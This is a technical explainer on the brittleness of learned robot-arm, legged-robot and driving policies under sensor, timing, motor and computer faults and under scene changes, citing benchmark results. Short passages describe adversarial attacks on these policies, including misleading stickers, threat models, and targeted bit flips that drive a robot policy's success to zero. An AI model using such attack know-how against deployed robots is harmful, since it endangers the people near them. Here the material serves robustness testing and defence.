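# Brittleness of learned robot and vehicle policies under faults and adversarial attacks, and how it is tested

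## How learned policies control robots and vehicles, and how errors grow

In robotics, a policy is the function that maps what a machine senses to its next action. Engineers used to write that function by hand, and for many factory robots they still do. But a growing number of robot arms and cars run a policy that a neural network learned from recordings of people doing the task or from trial and error. Learned policies handle clutter and variety better than hand-written rules do, but they can be brittle, meaning that a small or ordinary change in conditions causes a large loss of performance. Examples of such changes include a bumped camera, a worn motor, a different kitchen counter, and a sign designed to mislead the machine.

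Testers usually measure this by the success rate, the share of trials in which the machine completes its task. Relative robustness is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the success rate without it. An arm that completes 90 of 100 trials in good light and 45 of 100 in glare has a relative robustness of 0.5. The ratio does not show how the 55 failed trials in glare went wrong, which requires following the policy step by step.

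### One control cycle

A policy π maps an observation o (everything the policy receives at one moment) to an action a, written a = π(o). The machine carries out a, the world changes, and the sensors deliver a new o. This operation is closed-loop, meaning each action changes what the policy senses next.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. For example, someone types "put the mug on the shelf" to a robot arm that runs a VLA. A camera above the table and another on the wrist each capture an image, and sensors in the joints measure the joint angles and hand position (proprioception). The network uses the images, the instruction and the joint readings to compute an action (inference), typically a small displacement of the hand and a command to open or close the gripper. A conventional controller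 converts the action into motor torques, the arm moves, perhaps shifting the mug, and the next pair of images shows the result.

Most current robot policies output a sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) say they know of hardly any large robot-policy project since 2023 that doesn't use action chunks. The robot executes all or part of the chunk open-loop, meaning without using a new image, before running inference again, so the arm moves on outdated information for those few steps.

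An end-to-end driving system runs the same cycle, with one trained network between the sensors and the planned path or the controls. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a simple early example, a program trained to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart. Five times a second, the program shrank the game image to 25 by 19 pixels, multiplied each colour value by a learned weight, and set the joystick position to the sum of the results plus a constant. A present-day car has several cameras and uses a deep network instead of the weighted sum. The network often outputs a path for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller converts into a steering angle and pedal positions. At 50 km/h, a car that makes five decisions a second travels nearly three metres between decisions.

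Other self-driving cars use a modular stack, in which only some parts are learned. A perception module finds lanes, cars and pedestrians in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where the cars and pedestrians will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller follows it. Engineers may train the perception and prediction modules on data and write the planner as ordinary code. If the car brakes unnecessarily, they can check the modules' logged outputs to see whether perception detected a pedestrian who wasn't there or the planner misjudged a real one. An end-to-end network has no such intermediate outputs unless its designers add them.

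### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot arm by remote control or drives a car while a computer records each observation and the action the person took. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, training adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to the recorded action given the recorded observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train networks to label photographs, and it does not account for what happens after the action.

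Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a reward. The policy acts, often in a simulator because a real robot would break things. A formula scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike a cloned policy, this policy trains on situations its own actions have produced. But the simulator differs from the world, and the formula may reward something its author did not intend. Many builders combine cloning with reinforcement learning. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) describes two common recipes: training the cloned policy further with reinforcement learning, or keeping it fixed and training a second term that adds corrections to its actions.

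### Faults, shifts and attacks

Three kinds of problems can reach a policy through its sensors, and they require different tests. A fault is an unintended defect in a sensor, actuator, calibration, clock or computer, such as a dirty lens. In a distribution shift, every part works, but the conditions differ from those the policy learned in, as when a table has a wood grain that never appeared in the training data. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation chosen to make the policy fail or act as the attacker wants, such as a sticker with a pattern computed to make a robot arm reach for the wrong object.

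A tester may not be able to tell from the pixels alone whether mud or sabotage blurred a lens, since both can blur it equally well. Dirt lands by chance, so a tester can measure how often it causes a failure. An attacker looks for the worst place to put a smudge, so an average over random smudges badly understates the danger of an attack.

A result about attacks means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In one threat model, the attacker might have white-box access, meaning access to the policy's internal parameters, and be able to place a single printed sticker on the table to make a robot arm drop what it holds. In another, the attacker might have only black-box access, meaning they can try inputs and watch the outputs but cannot see the parameters. A policy may withstand a black-box attacker but fail immediately against one who has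 its parameters.

### Why small errors compound

A learned driving policy works in a closed loop, where each output affects the next input, so one error can make the next more likely. Image classifiers do not have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph does not make the next harder to label. If a driving network steers slightly wrong, the car ends up nearer the kerb. The camera then captures views that are rare in the training data because the demonstrator drove carefully, so the network's next output is less reliable.

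Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Up to its first mistake the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still on the expert's ground and ε applies. After the first mistake there is no guarantee at all, and in the worst case every remaining step costs the full 1. There are at most T such steps. The chance of a first mistake, added up over the whole task, is at most Tε. Multiplying the two gives

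J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the expert.

Now put in ε = 0.001 and T = 220, which is 44 seconds of driving at the kart's five decisions a second. The excess cost is at most 0.001 × 220² ≈ 48 units, out of a possible 220. If mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one during the run would be 1 − 0.999²²⁰, or about 20%. So a policy that agrees with its expert 99.9% of the time slips in one run out of five, and the bound allows each slip to spoil everything that follows. (With mistakes spread evenly over the run, the worst-case excess comes to about 23 units, because a slip at a random moment leaves only half the run to ruin. The figure of 48 allows for mistakes bunched at the start.)

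In real tasks the cost often grows more slowly than this, since a driver who drifts a little can steer back. But the bound is tight. Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which the cost does grow with the square of T.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes which states the training data cover. The learner first clones the expert's demonstrations. Then the learner drives, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached, and those pairs join the dataset. The learner retrains on everything collected so far and repeats the process. In the kart experiment, the track floated in space, so the kart fell when it steered off the edge. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of expert data, because the laps were nearly alike and held almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after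 15 rounds of about a thousand data points each. The expert data had the same gap in a second experiment, with Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck once it was pressed up against one.

Training on the learner's own states, as DAgger does, replaces T²ε with uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and with u = 1 the numbers above give 0.001 × 220 = 0.22 units instead of 48. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because the policy must achieve the same ε on its own, messier states, and the full guarantee includes an additional constant that may well exceed 0.22. If one wrong action sends the vehicle over a cliff, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.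 DAgger also requires letting a half-trained policy drive while an expert labels its mistakes, which is harmless in a racing game but risky on a public road.

### Later theory, on both sides

The effect of task length on error depends on the kind of actions the policy outputs. When actions are discrete, such as moves on a chessboard, a longer task may do no harm to a clone that minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the expert's action. Foster and colleagues showed this in 2024, according to the summary in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). The result may not hold for learners that cannot represent the expert's behaviour exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies that case and again uses interaction with the environment to avoid quadratic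 growth in error.

Robots are a harder case because actions such as steering angles are real numbers. The quadratic bound counts an action as right only if it equals the expert's, and the 2024 result uses a distance that is equivalent when the expert is deterministic. A network that outputs 4.01 degrees where the expert chose 4.00 therefore counts as wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues show this formally for functions on the interval from 0 to 1. From n samples, a learner can reduce the average error to 1/n, yet the expected share of exact matches stays at zero. So ε equals 1, and the T²ε bound is uninformative.

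The paper instead proves a worse result. It constructs control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. In these problems, any smooth clone with at most a fixed amount of random noise has an execution error of order 1.05ᵀ times its error on the training data, up to a ceiling. At T = 220 that factor is about 46,000, so the error reaches the ceiling long before then. The proof uses demonstrations that fit two different systems, each with its own expert, where either expert's behaviour would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert.

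This worst case was constructed deliberately, and it can be avoided. Even simple cloned policies behave well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of possible states. More complex policies can also avoid the problem, including those that output several actions at a time (action chunking) and diffusion policies, which generate an action by removing noise from a random starting point in several passes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking and exploratory demonstrations each prevent errors from growing exponentially, under different conditions. The exception is when the physical system itself amplifies disturbances, in which case no method that only observes the expert is enough.

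Lazzati and colleagues compared policies that output one action at a time with chunked ones on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated table-top and household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Chunking raised success from 58.1% to 91.6% on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and from 19.8% to 88.7% on LIBERO-10. A policy that decides at every step, but uses an observation from several steps earlier, did as well as chunking on LIBERO, which contradicts the popular explanation that chunking helps by leaving fewer decisions in which to err. The older observation predates the policy's latest errors, so it looks more like the training data. Under their smoothness assumptions, chunks of ten reduce the worst-case growth of an error from a factor of 2 per step to about 1.27, and the delayed policy gets the same reduction. On a precise hanging task in another simulator, however, the delayed policy reached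 only 51.6% success, against 75.2% for chunking. They attribute this gap to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy in effect learns many predictors of the same action.

The guarantee for chunking requires that the robot and its surroundings damp small errors while a chunk runs. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by changing one action by about as much as the policy typically errs, then tracking the deviation from an undisturbed run. The deviation clearly shrank in few states. In demonstrations of a simple lifting task, it clearly shrank in none, while it clearly grew in 70% of states over the next 8 steps and in 21% over the next 24. The deviation jumps early and then levels off. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the growth but seldom reversed it. The study is a single-author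 preprint confined to simulation. If the results hold, errors mostly persist without growing out of control, and the policy has to learn to correct them from examples of recovery. The results are also a reason to add a runtime monitor, which watches the policy and can hand over control.

### The right action for the wrong reason

Unlike the random mistakes discussed so far, some mistakes are systematic, because the policy has learned to rely on a cue that accompanied the right action in the training data but didn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two identical networks are trained to imitate the driver, one from images that show the dashboard and the other from images in which it is masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the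 network trained without the dashboard drives properly on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after braking, nothing prompts it to start braking.

They call this causal misidentification, though most later authors say causal confusion. It is hard to detect because the misleading cue also predicts actions in the held-out demonstrations that developers use for validation. De Haan and colleagues cite driving results by Wang and colleagues in the near-photorealistic game GTA V. Adding the car's own recent trajectory to the input improved prediction of held-out expert actions (perplexity, for which lower is better, fell from 0.989 to 0.834), but in actual driving it cut the distance covered from 269 to 145 and raised collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so recent motion predicts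 the next action well even though it doesn't explain why the driver is braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this special case, in which the previous action is the misleading cue, the copycat problem.

To solve this problem, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which inputs the policy should use. They train one network that can run on any subset of its inputs. They then test different subsets in the environment, or ask an expert about the states on which the subsets disagree most, and keep the subset that works. Testing subsets on a real car raises the same difficulty as DAgger. Later methods change how the network is trained. Some mask whole objects in the image at random, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to train the network to focus on the same parts of the scene.

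The same problem occurs on a bigger scale with large robot datasets, where it is usually called shortcut learning. The policy exploits a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, and fails once that correlation breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces this to limited variety within each sub-dataset and sharp differences between sub-datasets. If every drawer-opening video comes from one laboratory with one camera angle, the network can identify the task from the background and reach a low training error while ignoring the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) suggests that a VLA trained on such data may be blending motions that it selects by the scene's appearance, and cites studies that found internal features tied to memorised trajectories. More data helps only if it adds the missing variation, such as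 the same drawer from other angles or other tasks in front of the same background. Where new recordings are too expensive, Xing and colleagues found that carefully chosen alterations of existing data can reduce the reliance on shortcuts, in simulation and on real robots.

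## Faults in sensors, calibration, timing and motors

A robot whose policy has learned the right rule can still fail when its hardware changes, such as when someone knocks a camera, a motor weakens, or a busy computer responds late. Breaking real robots in thousands of controlled ways would cost too much, so most measurements for robot arms come from simulation. Two benchmarks from late 2026 provide many of these measurements. Both use LIBERO's simulated household tasks and keep each task's goal the same.

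### Two sets of simulated faults

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's hardware and setup, varying eleven properties one at a time at five severities each. These properties included the camera's position, the arm's response to commands and the size of the gripper pads. Nine VLAs ran 881,500 episodes in all. For the eight that attempted all four groups of LIBERO tasks, the pooled success rate fell from 93.2% without faults to 91.4% at the lowest severity, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the highest.

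The faults at the highest severity are large, including a camera twisted by 25 degrees and an arm base moved by 15 cm, and Cui and colleagues do not claim that their severity levels match the drift of real machines. But the tasks generally remained possible. For example, when a fault rotated the arm's commands, replays of human demonstrations that included the opposite rotation succeeded about as often as replays without the fault. A policy that could detect this fault and adjust for it would therefore have lost little performance.

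The benchmark divides faults by whether a camera image shows them. An observable fault, such as a shifted camera mount, changes the image even if the arm and the objects stay still. A latent fault, such as an arm that moves too little on each command, doesn't change that image and affects the policy only through the arm's motion or its reported position. A technician can find a shifted camera by comparing new images with old ones, but that check would miss the arm fault.

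*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 perturbations of images, instructions, joint readings, commands and surroundings, each at three severities. Seven VLAs ran 93,800 episodes. Their success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without perturbations and from 40% to 63% with them.

The study compares models that differ in ordinary skill by their relative robustness, which is the perturbed success rate divided by the clean (unperturbed) one. The VLA π0.5 completed 97.00% of clean episodes and 62.68% of perturbed ones, so its relative robustness is about 65% (62.68 / 97.00). UniVLA, another VLA, scored only 50% (39.68 / 79.00). A poor policy can still have a high ratio, since one that succeeds in 10 of 100 clean trials and 9 of 100 perturbed ones would score 90%. The result also depends on the mix of faults, and ten of the 22 perturbations in this study affect images.

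Some of the loss in these figures may not come from the faults. Saving the camera images as JPEGs at quality 90, a change few people would notice, lowered π0.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5%. At the mildest setting, its success rate did not exceed 76% under any of the 22 perturbations, but it rose from 75.5% with one irrelevant object on the table to 93.0% with five. Something common to most of the perturbed runs probably lowers success by itself. If so, comparisons between faults within this benchmark are more reliable than the absolute losses.

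### Blurred, blocked and missing images

Covering part of the input image with a polygon did more harm on average than any other perturbation Chen and colleagues tried. Mean relative robustness across the seven models was 32.7% under this perturbation. π0.5 completed 62.0% of episodes with a tenth of the image covered, 45.0% with a fifth and 21.5% with two fifths.

Motion blur, which occurs when a camera shakes during an exposure, smears each point of the scene along a line. It separated the models more widely than any other hardware fault in the benchmark, with relative robustness ranging from 2.3% for UniVLA to 68.6% for TBD-VLA. With a smear of 5 pixels, UniVLA succeeded in only 4.0% of episodes, while π0.5 succeeded in 65.0%. At 15 pixels, π0.5 succeeded in only 0.5%, while TBD-VLA still succeeded in 64.5%. A test using only mild blur would have ranked π0.5 and TBD-VLA as equals. The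 benchmark compares finished models that differ in both design and training, so it cannot show which difference makes TBD-VLA more robust to blur.

Cars usually carry several cameras, so losing some of them can still leave a partial view of the road. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested the effect of losing cameras on BridgeAD, an end-to-end driving model, using nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city drives. With all cameras, the planned path was on average 0.59 m from the one the human driver took, and 0.09% of plans led to a collision. These figures rose to 0.68 m and 0.22% with only the front camera, and to 2.76 m and 1.83% with blank images.

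The collision rate below 2% for a car without any images is weak evidence of safety because the test was open-loop. The recorded car followed the human's route whatever the model planned, so a bad plan did not affect what the model saw next. In a closed-loop simulator test in the same paper, BridgeAD succeeded in only 22.7% of cases with its cameras working normally.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared recorded and real driving using 41 perturbations of camera data and 31 of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The perturbations included sensor noise, blur, missing lidar beams and misaligned lidar points. The researchers applied them first to recordings and then to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street with a 30 km/h limit.

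For one network that steered from camera images alone, some perturbations hardly changed the average steering error on recordings but still caused lane departures or collisions on the street. The average can stay almost the same despite a few large, sudden errors, and one of those can be enough to move the car out of its lane. A separate modular system grouped lidar points into objects and planned around them. Lidar faults mostly made it miss objects, while the positions of those it did find stayed fairly accurate. But the number of missed objects was a poor predictor of driving failures, because the effect of missing an object depends on where it is. For example, missing a parked car behind the vehicle has little effect on the next steering command.

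### Cameras and arms out of alignment

At middle severity, moving the fixed camera to a new mount lowered success more than any other fault in LIBERO-RIG. Pooled success fell to 44.8% when the camera moved 20 degrees around the workspace and 20% closer or farther away, still pointing at the centre. Twisting the camera in place and moving the robot's base caused the next-largest losses.

At the next severity, OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open-source VLA OpenVLA, succeeded in only 23% of episodes in one group of tasks, even though the goal objects were visible in every episode. A policy trained with one camera position can learn that a mug at a certain place in the image requires a certain hand movement. After the camera moves, that place in the image corresponds to a different place on the table.

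Camera-to-arm calibration relates directions in the image to directions of arm movement. Cui and colleagues simulated a calibration error by rotating every commanded motion about the vertical axis by 2 to 25 degrees. The fault doesn't change the first image of the episode, so the error appears only once the arm moves.

The fault lowered the success rates of eight of the nine models to between 46.0% and 78.1%, averaged over the five severities. The exception was X-VLA, which succeeded 96.8% of the time with the fault and 97.6% without it. X-VLA outputs absolute poses (the position and orientation the hand should reach), whereas the other models output relative motions, such as "3 cm forward from here".

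Suppose the hand must travel 20 cm and the fault rotates its motion by 15 degrees. If the policy issues the whole movement as a series of relative motions, each one is 15 degrees off course, and the hand ends up 2 × 20 × sin(7.5°) ≈ 5.2 cm from the target. The policy may correct this when it receives new images, but not while it is executing a chunk of actions.

With an absolute goal, the controller measures the remaining distance again at each control step. After the first 20 cm of travel the hand is again 5.2 cm away, but the controller now aims at the same goal from there. It rotates the remaining 5.2 cm by the same 15 degrees and lands about 1.4 cm away, then 0.4 cm. The error shrinks to about a quarter each time. (A real arm moves in smaller steps, which also converge.)

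Cui and colleagues call the link between absolute poses and robustness an association, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and chunk length. The advantage also depends on how they modelled the fault, which rotates the direction of travel but leaves the goal correct. If a bad calibration shifted the goal's coordinates, the controller would bring the hand accurately to the wrong place. Absolute poses also did not help X-VLA when the camera moved, and its success averaged 29.5% across the five camera positions.

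### Wrong joint and hand readings

The two benchmarks appear to give conflicting results on faulty proprioception. Cui and colleagues added random noise to the hand position and orientation that the policy receives. At middle severity, pooled success was 93.1%, practically the same as without the noise. Chen and colleagues also added noise to the hand pose, but found it the second most harmful of their 22 perturbations, with a mean relative robustness of 39.1%.

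Neither the choice of models nor the size of the noise explains the gap. Both benchmarks include π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of up to 5 cm and 8 degrees. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues tested 1 cm with 5 degrees, 3 cm with 10 degrees and 5 cm with 15 degrees. OpenVLA-OFT kept more than 90% of its normal success under the harshest noise in LIBERO-RIG, but dropped from 92.5% to 52.0% under the mildest in LIBERO-MOR, which is smaller in both distance and angle. When Cui and colleagues replaced the model's readings with random or frozen values, its success on one group of tasks stayed at the normal 97.0%. They conclude that it locates the arm from the images.

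A more likely explanation is where the noise enters. The policy receives the hand's pose as one of its inputs, and the conventional controller uses its own measurement of the pose to move the arm. LIBERO-RIG normally corrupts only the pose given to the policy, so the arm still executes each command correctly. In a control test, Cui and colleagues injected the same noise into the controller's pose estimate instead. The table compares the results for OpenVLA-OFT with those from LIBERO-MOR.

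| Position noise | Cui and colleagues, policy's copy only | Cui and colleagues, controller's estimate | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% | – |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% | – |
| 1 cm | 97.2% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 cm | 96.0% | 47.0% | – |
| 3 cm | – | – | 24.0% |
| 5 cm | – | – | 11.5% |

With 2 cm of noise, success was 96.0% when only the policy received the noise and 47.0% when the controller did. The success rates in LIBERO-MOR look closer to the results with noise in the controller, though its tests cover all four groups of tasks and include larger rotations.

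The description of LIBERO-MOR doesn't make clear whether pose noise affects only the policy's readings or also the arm's motion. The text describes the noise as a change to the policy's inputs, but a list of settings gives its injection point as "State" and that of missing readings as "Sensor". The results for π0.5 suggest that the noise does reach the arm's motion. With all its readings replaced by zeros, π0.5 still succeeded in 70.5% of episodes, but with 5 cm of pose noise it succeeded in only 31.0%. A policy that succeeds that often without its readings should not do so much worse when only those readings are noisy.

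The results for OpenVLA-OFT complicate this explanation. In LIBERO-MOR, its score fell to 6.5% when zeros replaced its readings, but in LIBERO-RIG, random or frozen readings did no harm. The two teams may have run different versions of the model or connected it to the simulator differently. The conflict will remain unresolved until someone repeats the LIBERO-MOR test and verifies that the controller's estimate is uncorrupted.

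The controller result matters more for a real robot, because a faulty joint encoder (the sensor that measures a joint's angle) usually feeds both the policy and the controller. LIBERO-RIG's standard test therefore understates the danger, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. The test also makes some models, such as NORA and MolmoAct, look robust. They scored exactly the same with and without the noise because their code never passes the readings to the network. X-VLA, which does use the readings, lost about 20 percentage points at the highest severity.

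### Late and dropped commands

An occasional lost command does little harm, because the next image shows that the arm has not moved far enough and the policy can command the motion again. But a constant delay affects every correction. The arm has already moved by the time it responds to an image, so the policy tends to correct too much or too late.

Chen and colleagues dropped 5%, 10% or 20% of commands and, in separate tests, delayed all commands by one, three or five control steps. Delays reduced performance more than dropped commands did for every model, with a mean relative robustness of 47.7% for delays and 70.2% for dropped commands. π0.5 succeeded in 72.5% of episodes with 20% of its commands dropped, but in only 35.0% with a five-step delay, which is a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual 20 steps per second.

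LIBERO's objects stay still until the robot touches them, so it does not show how delay affects tasks with moving targets. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this. In its basic setup, the arm stops while the network computes and then executes five actions. With a target moving at 10 cm per second, a 100-millisecond inference time cut π0.5's success at placing a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even 200 milliseconds lowered success by only a few percentage points. This is consistent with LIBERO-MOR, because an arm that waits for its next command is still where the last image showed it.

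Moving targets cause trouble partly because the image goes out of date. If inference takes L control steps and the robot then executes H actions, the average age of the image behind an action is

(H − 1)/2 + L

steps. With H = 5 and L = 2 this is 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds, in which the plate moves 2 cm. The bowl must land within about 3 cm of the plate's centre, so much of the margin is gone before the policy makes any error of its own.

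The pauses do more harm in tasks that need steady motion, because an arm that keeps stopping cannot keep up with a moving basket or hold on to a moving drawer. Running inference while the arm moves (asynchronous execution) removes the pauses. In the basket task with a 200-millisecond inference time, it raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%, even though the images were no more recent. For placing the bowl, where accuracy matters more, it did not reliably restore success at that delay.

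*DelayOPSD* (2026) reports tests on real robots with an inference time of about 190 milliseconds. On a basket task, simple asynchronous execution lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points compared with pausing the arm, but successful attempts took 29 seconds instead of 39.

Running a controller at the wrong rate is another timing fault. LIBERO's policies are trained at 20 commands per second, and in each 50-millisecond interval the arm completes only about 17% of the commanded movement. The policies therefore learn to command much larger movements than they need. At five commands per second, the arm has time to complete about 64% of each commanded movement, so it overshoots. In one sequence that Cui and colleagues replayed at both rates, the hand travelled 17.4 cm at the slower rate, compared with 4.8 cm at the faster one. Pooled success at the slower rate was 15.3%. Cui and colleagues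 had predicted that this fault would be mild, and they report that they were wrong.

The slower rate also lengthens the time between new images. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions per inference, so it went 1.6 seconds between images instead of 0.4, and its success rate fell to 9.9% of normal. Allowing four times as long for the task raised this to 20.6%, while restoring roughly the original interval between images raised it to 80.3%. Executing fewer actions per inference would therefore make a policy less sensitive to this fault, but would require more computation.

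### Weak and locked motors

Many policies for robot arms tolerate errors in how far the arm moves fairly well. Cui and colleagues scaled every command up or down by 5% to 50%, and most models' success rates fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on average. The policy can repeat a movement that fell short, as it can after a dropped command, though grasping leaves less room for repeated attempts than reaching does. At the 50% error, Cosmos Policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 61.8% and MolmoAct's from 84.5% to 55.0%.

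Walking robots have less time to correct a weak movement, because they can fall if a leg gives way. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) names locked joints and power loss as the two faults that researchers study most. A joint locks when a broken gear or jammed transmission stops or severely restricts its movement. In a power loss, the motor produces less torque than it should, or none, and the joint may swing freely.

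*FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a policy for a legged robot with an arm, expresses power loss as

τ′ = kτ

where τ is the torque the controller requests, τ′ the torque the joint delivers, and k a number between 0 (dead) and 1 (healthy). For a locked joint, it limits the commanded angle to within 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, of a fixed position. The two faults require different responses. A leg locked straight may still carry weight, but one with a dead knee motor folds under load.

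A robot may have no sensor that detects a dead motor, so the policy has to infer the fault from how the joints have been moving. *Beyond Topology* (2025) gave walking policies the last 30 sets of observations. It disabled each of the 12 joints of a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, one at a time while the robot walked at 1 metre per second. A policy that used the symmetry of the robot's body earned the highest average reward of seven methods for hip, thigh and calf failures. It also followed its commanded motion better on the real robot with a failed rear calf joint. But reward combines several aspects of walking in one number and does not show how often the robots fell.

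*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes more severe failures on the same kind of robot. When one leg fails, training encourages the robot to shift its weight towards the other three. When both hind legs fail, the robot has to drag its body. A single policy would need to learn both trotting and dragging, so the paper trains separate expert policies for different failures. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* cut all torque to a joint of the physical 68 kg robot Kyon while it was moving. The policy also controls how fast the robot steps, so it can change the gait when a leg weakens.

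### Bit errors in the computer

The computer that runs a policy can also make mistakes. It stores each number as a string of bits, and a fault can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers sometimes lower the chip's voltage to save battery power, even though this makes flips more likely. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair most flips in stored numbers, but errors that arise during a calculation are harder to catch.

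In *BERRY* (2023), a drone policy's success at navigating around obstacles fell below 85% once more than one in 10,000 bits were wrong. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected calculation errors into JARVIS-1, which plays Minecraft. Its language model divides a goal such as "obtain an iron sword" into subtasks, and a smaller network chooses each action. Both parts tolerated about one error in ten million bits, but as the error rate rose further, the language model failed much sooner than the action network.

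Xie and colleagues trace the language model's weakness to a few unusually large values inside it and to the normalisation steps that follow. Normalisation rescales a group of values together, so one large wrong value can distort the correct ones. The action network also has more chances to recover, because one poor move among hundreds rarely determines whether a subtask succeeds.

Results on random bit flips in VLAs conflict. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found 300 random flips in the stored weights harmless. In a model of OpenVLA's size, with seven billion 8-bit weights, that is about one bit in 190 million. But in *FlipVLA* (2026), random flips reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to zero. Either the number of flips or the number format could explain the difference. One flip in an 8-bit integer changes its value by at most half its range, but a flip in the exponent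 of a floating-point number can make a weight many orders of magnitude larger.

The location of bit flips can matter far more than their number. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, three deliberately chosen flips reduced the success rate in simulation from 88% to 0% over 50 trials. Protecting a single layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, kept the policy working through 100 chosen flips.

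## Changes in viewpoint, scene, weather and wording

A policy can fail under a distribution shift even when its hardware works and nobody interferes. Training determines the policy's actions only for inputs similar to the demonstrations, and many rules fit those inputs equally well. If a mug stands within a few centimetres of the same spot in every demonstration, a network that learns to reach for the mug will have nearly the same training error as one that learns to reach for the spot. Testers can distinguish the two networks only by moving the mug.

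Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each task in LIBERO's standard tests has the same instruction, scene, objects and goal as a training task, with only small shifts in where the objects start. A success rate above 95% on these tests therefore doesn't show which rule the network learned.

### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven conditions of the LIBERO tasks one at a time and tested ten VLAs on the altered tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the VLAs. "Pose" means the arm's starting pose, "noise" covers blur and fog in the images, and "layout" covers extra objects and moved targets.

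| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
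| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose reduced success rates by far the most. The success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Across all ten models, camera changes lowered success rates by an average of 62 percentage points and pose changes by 60, compared with 25 for rewording and 23 for new backgrounds.

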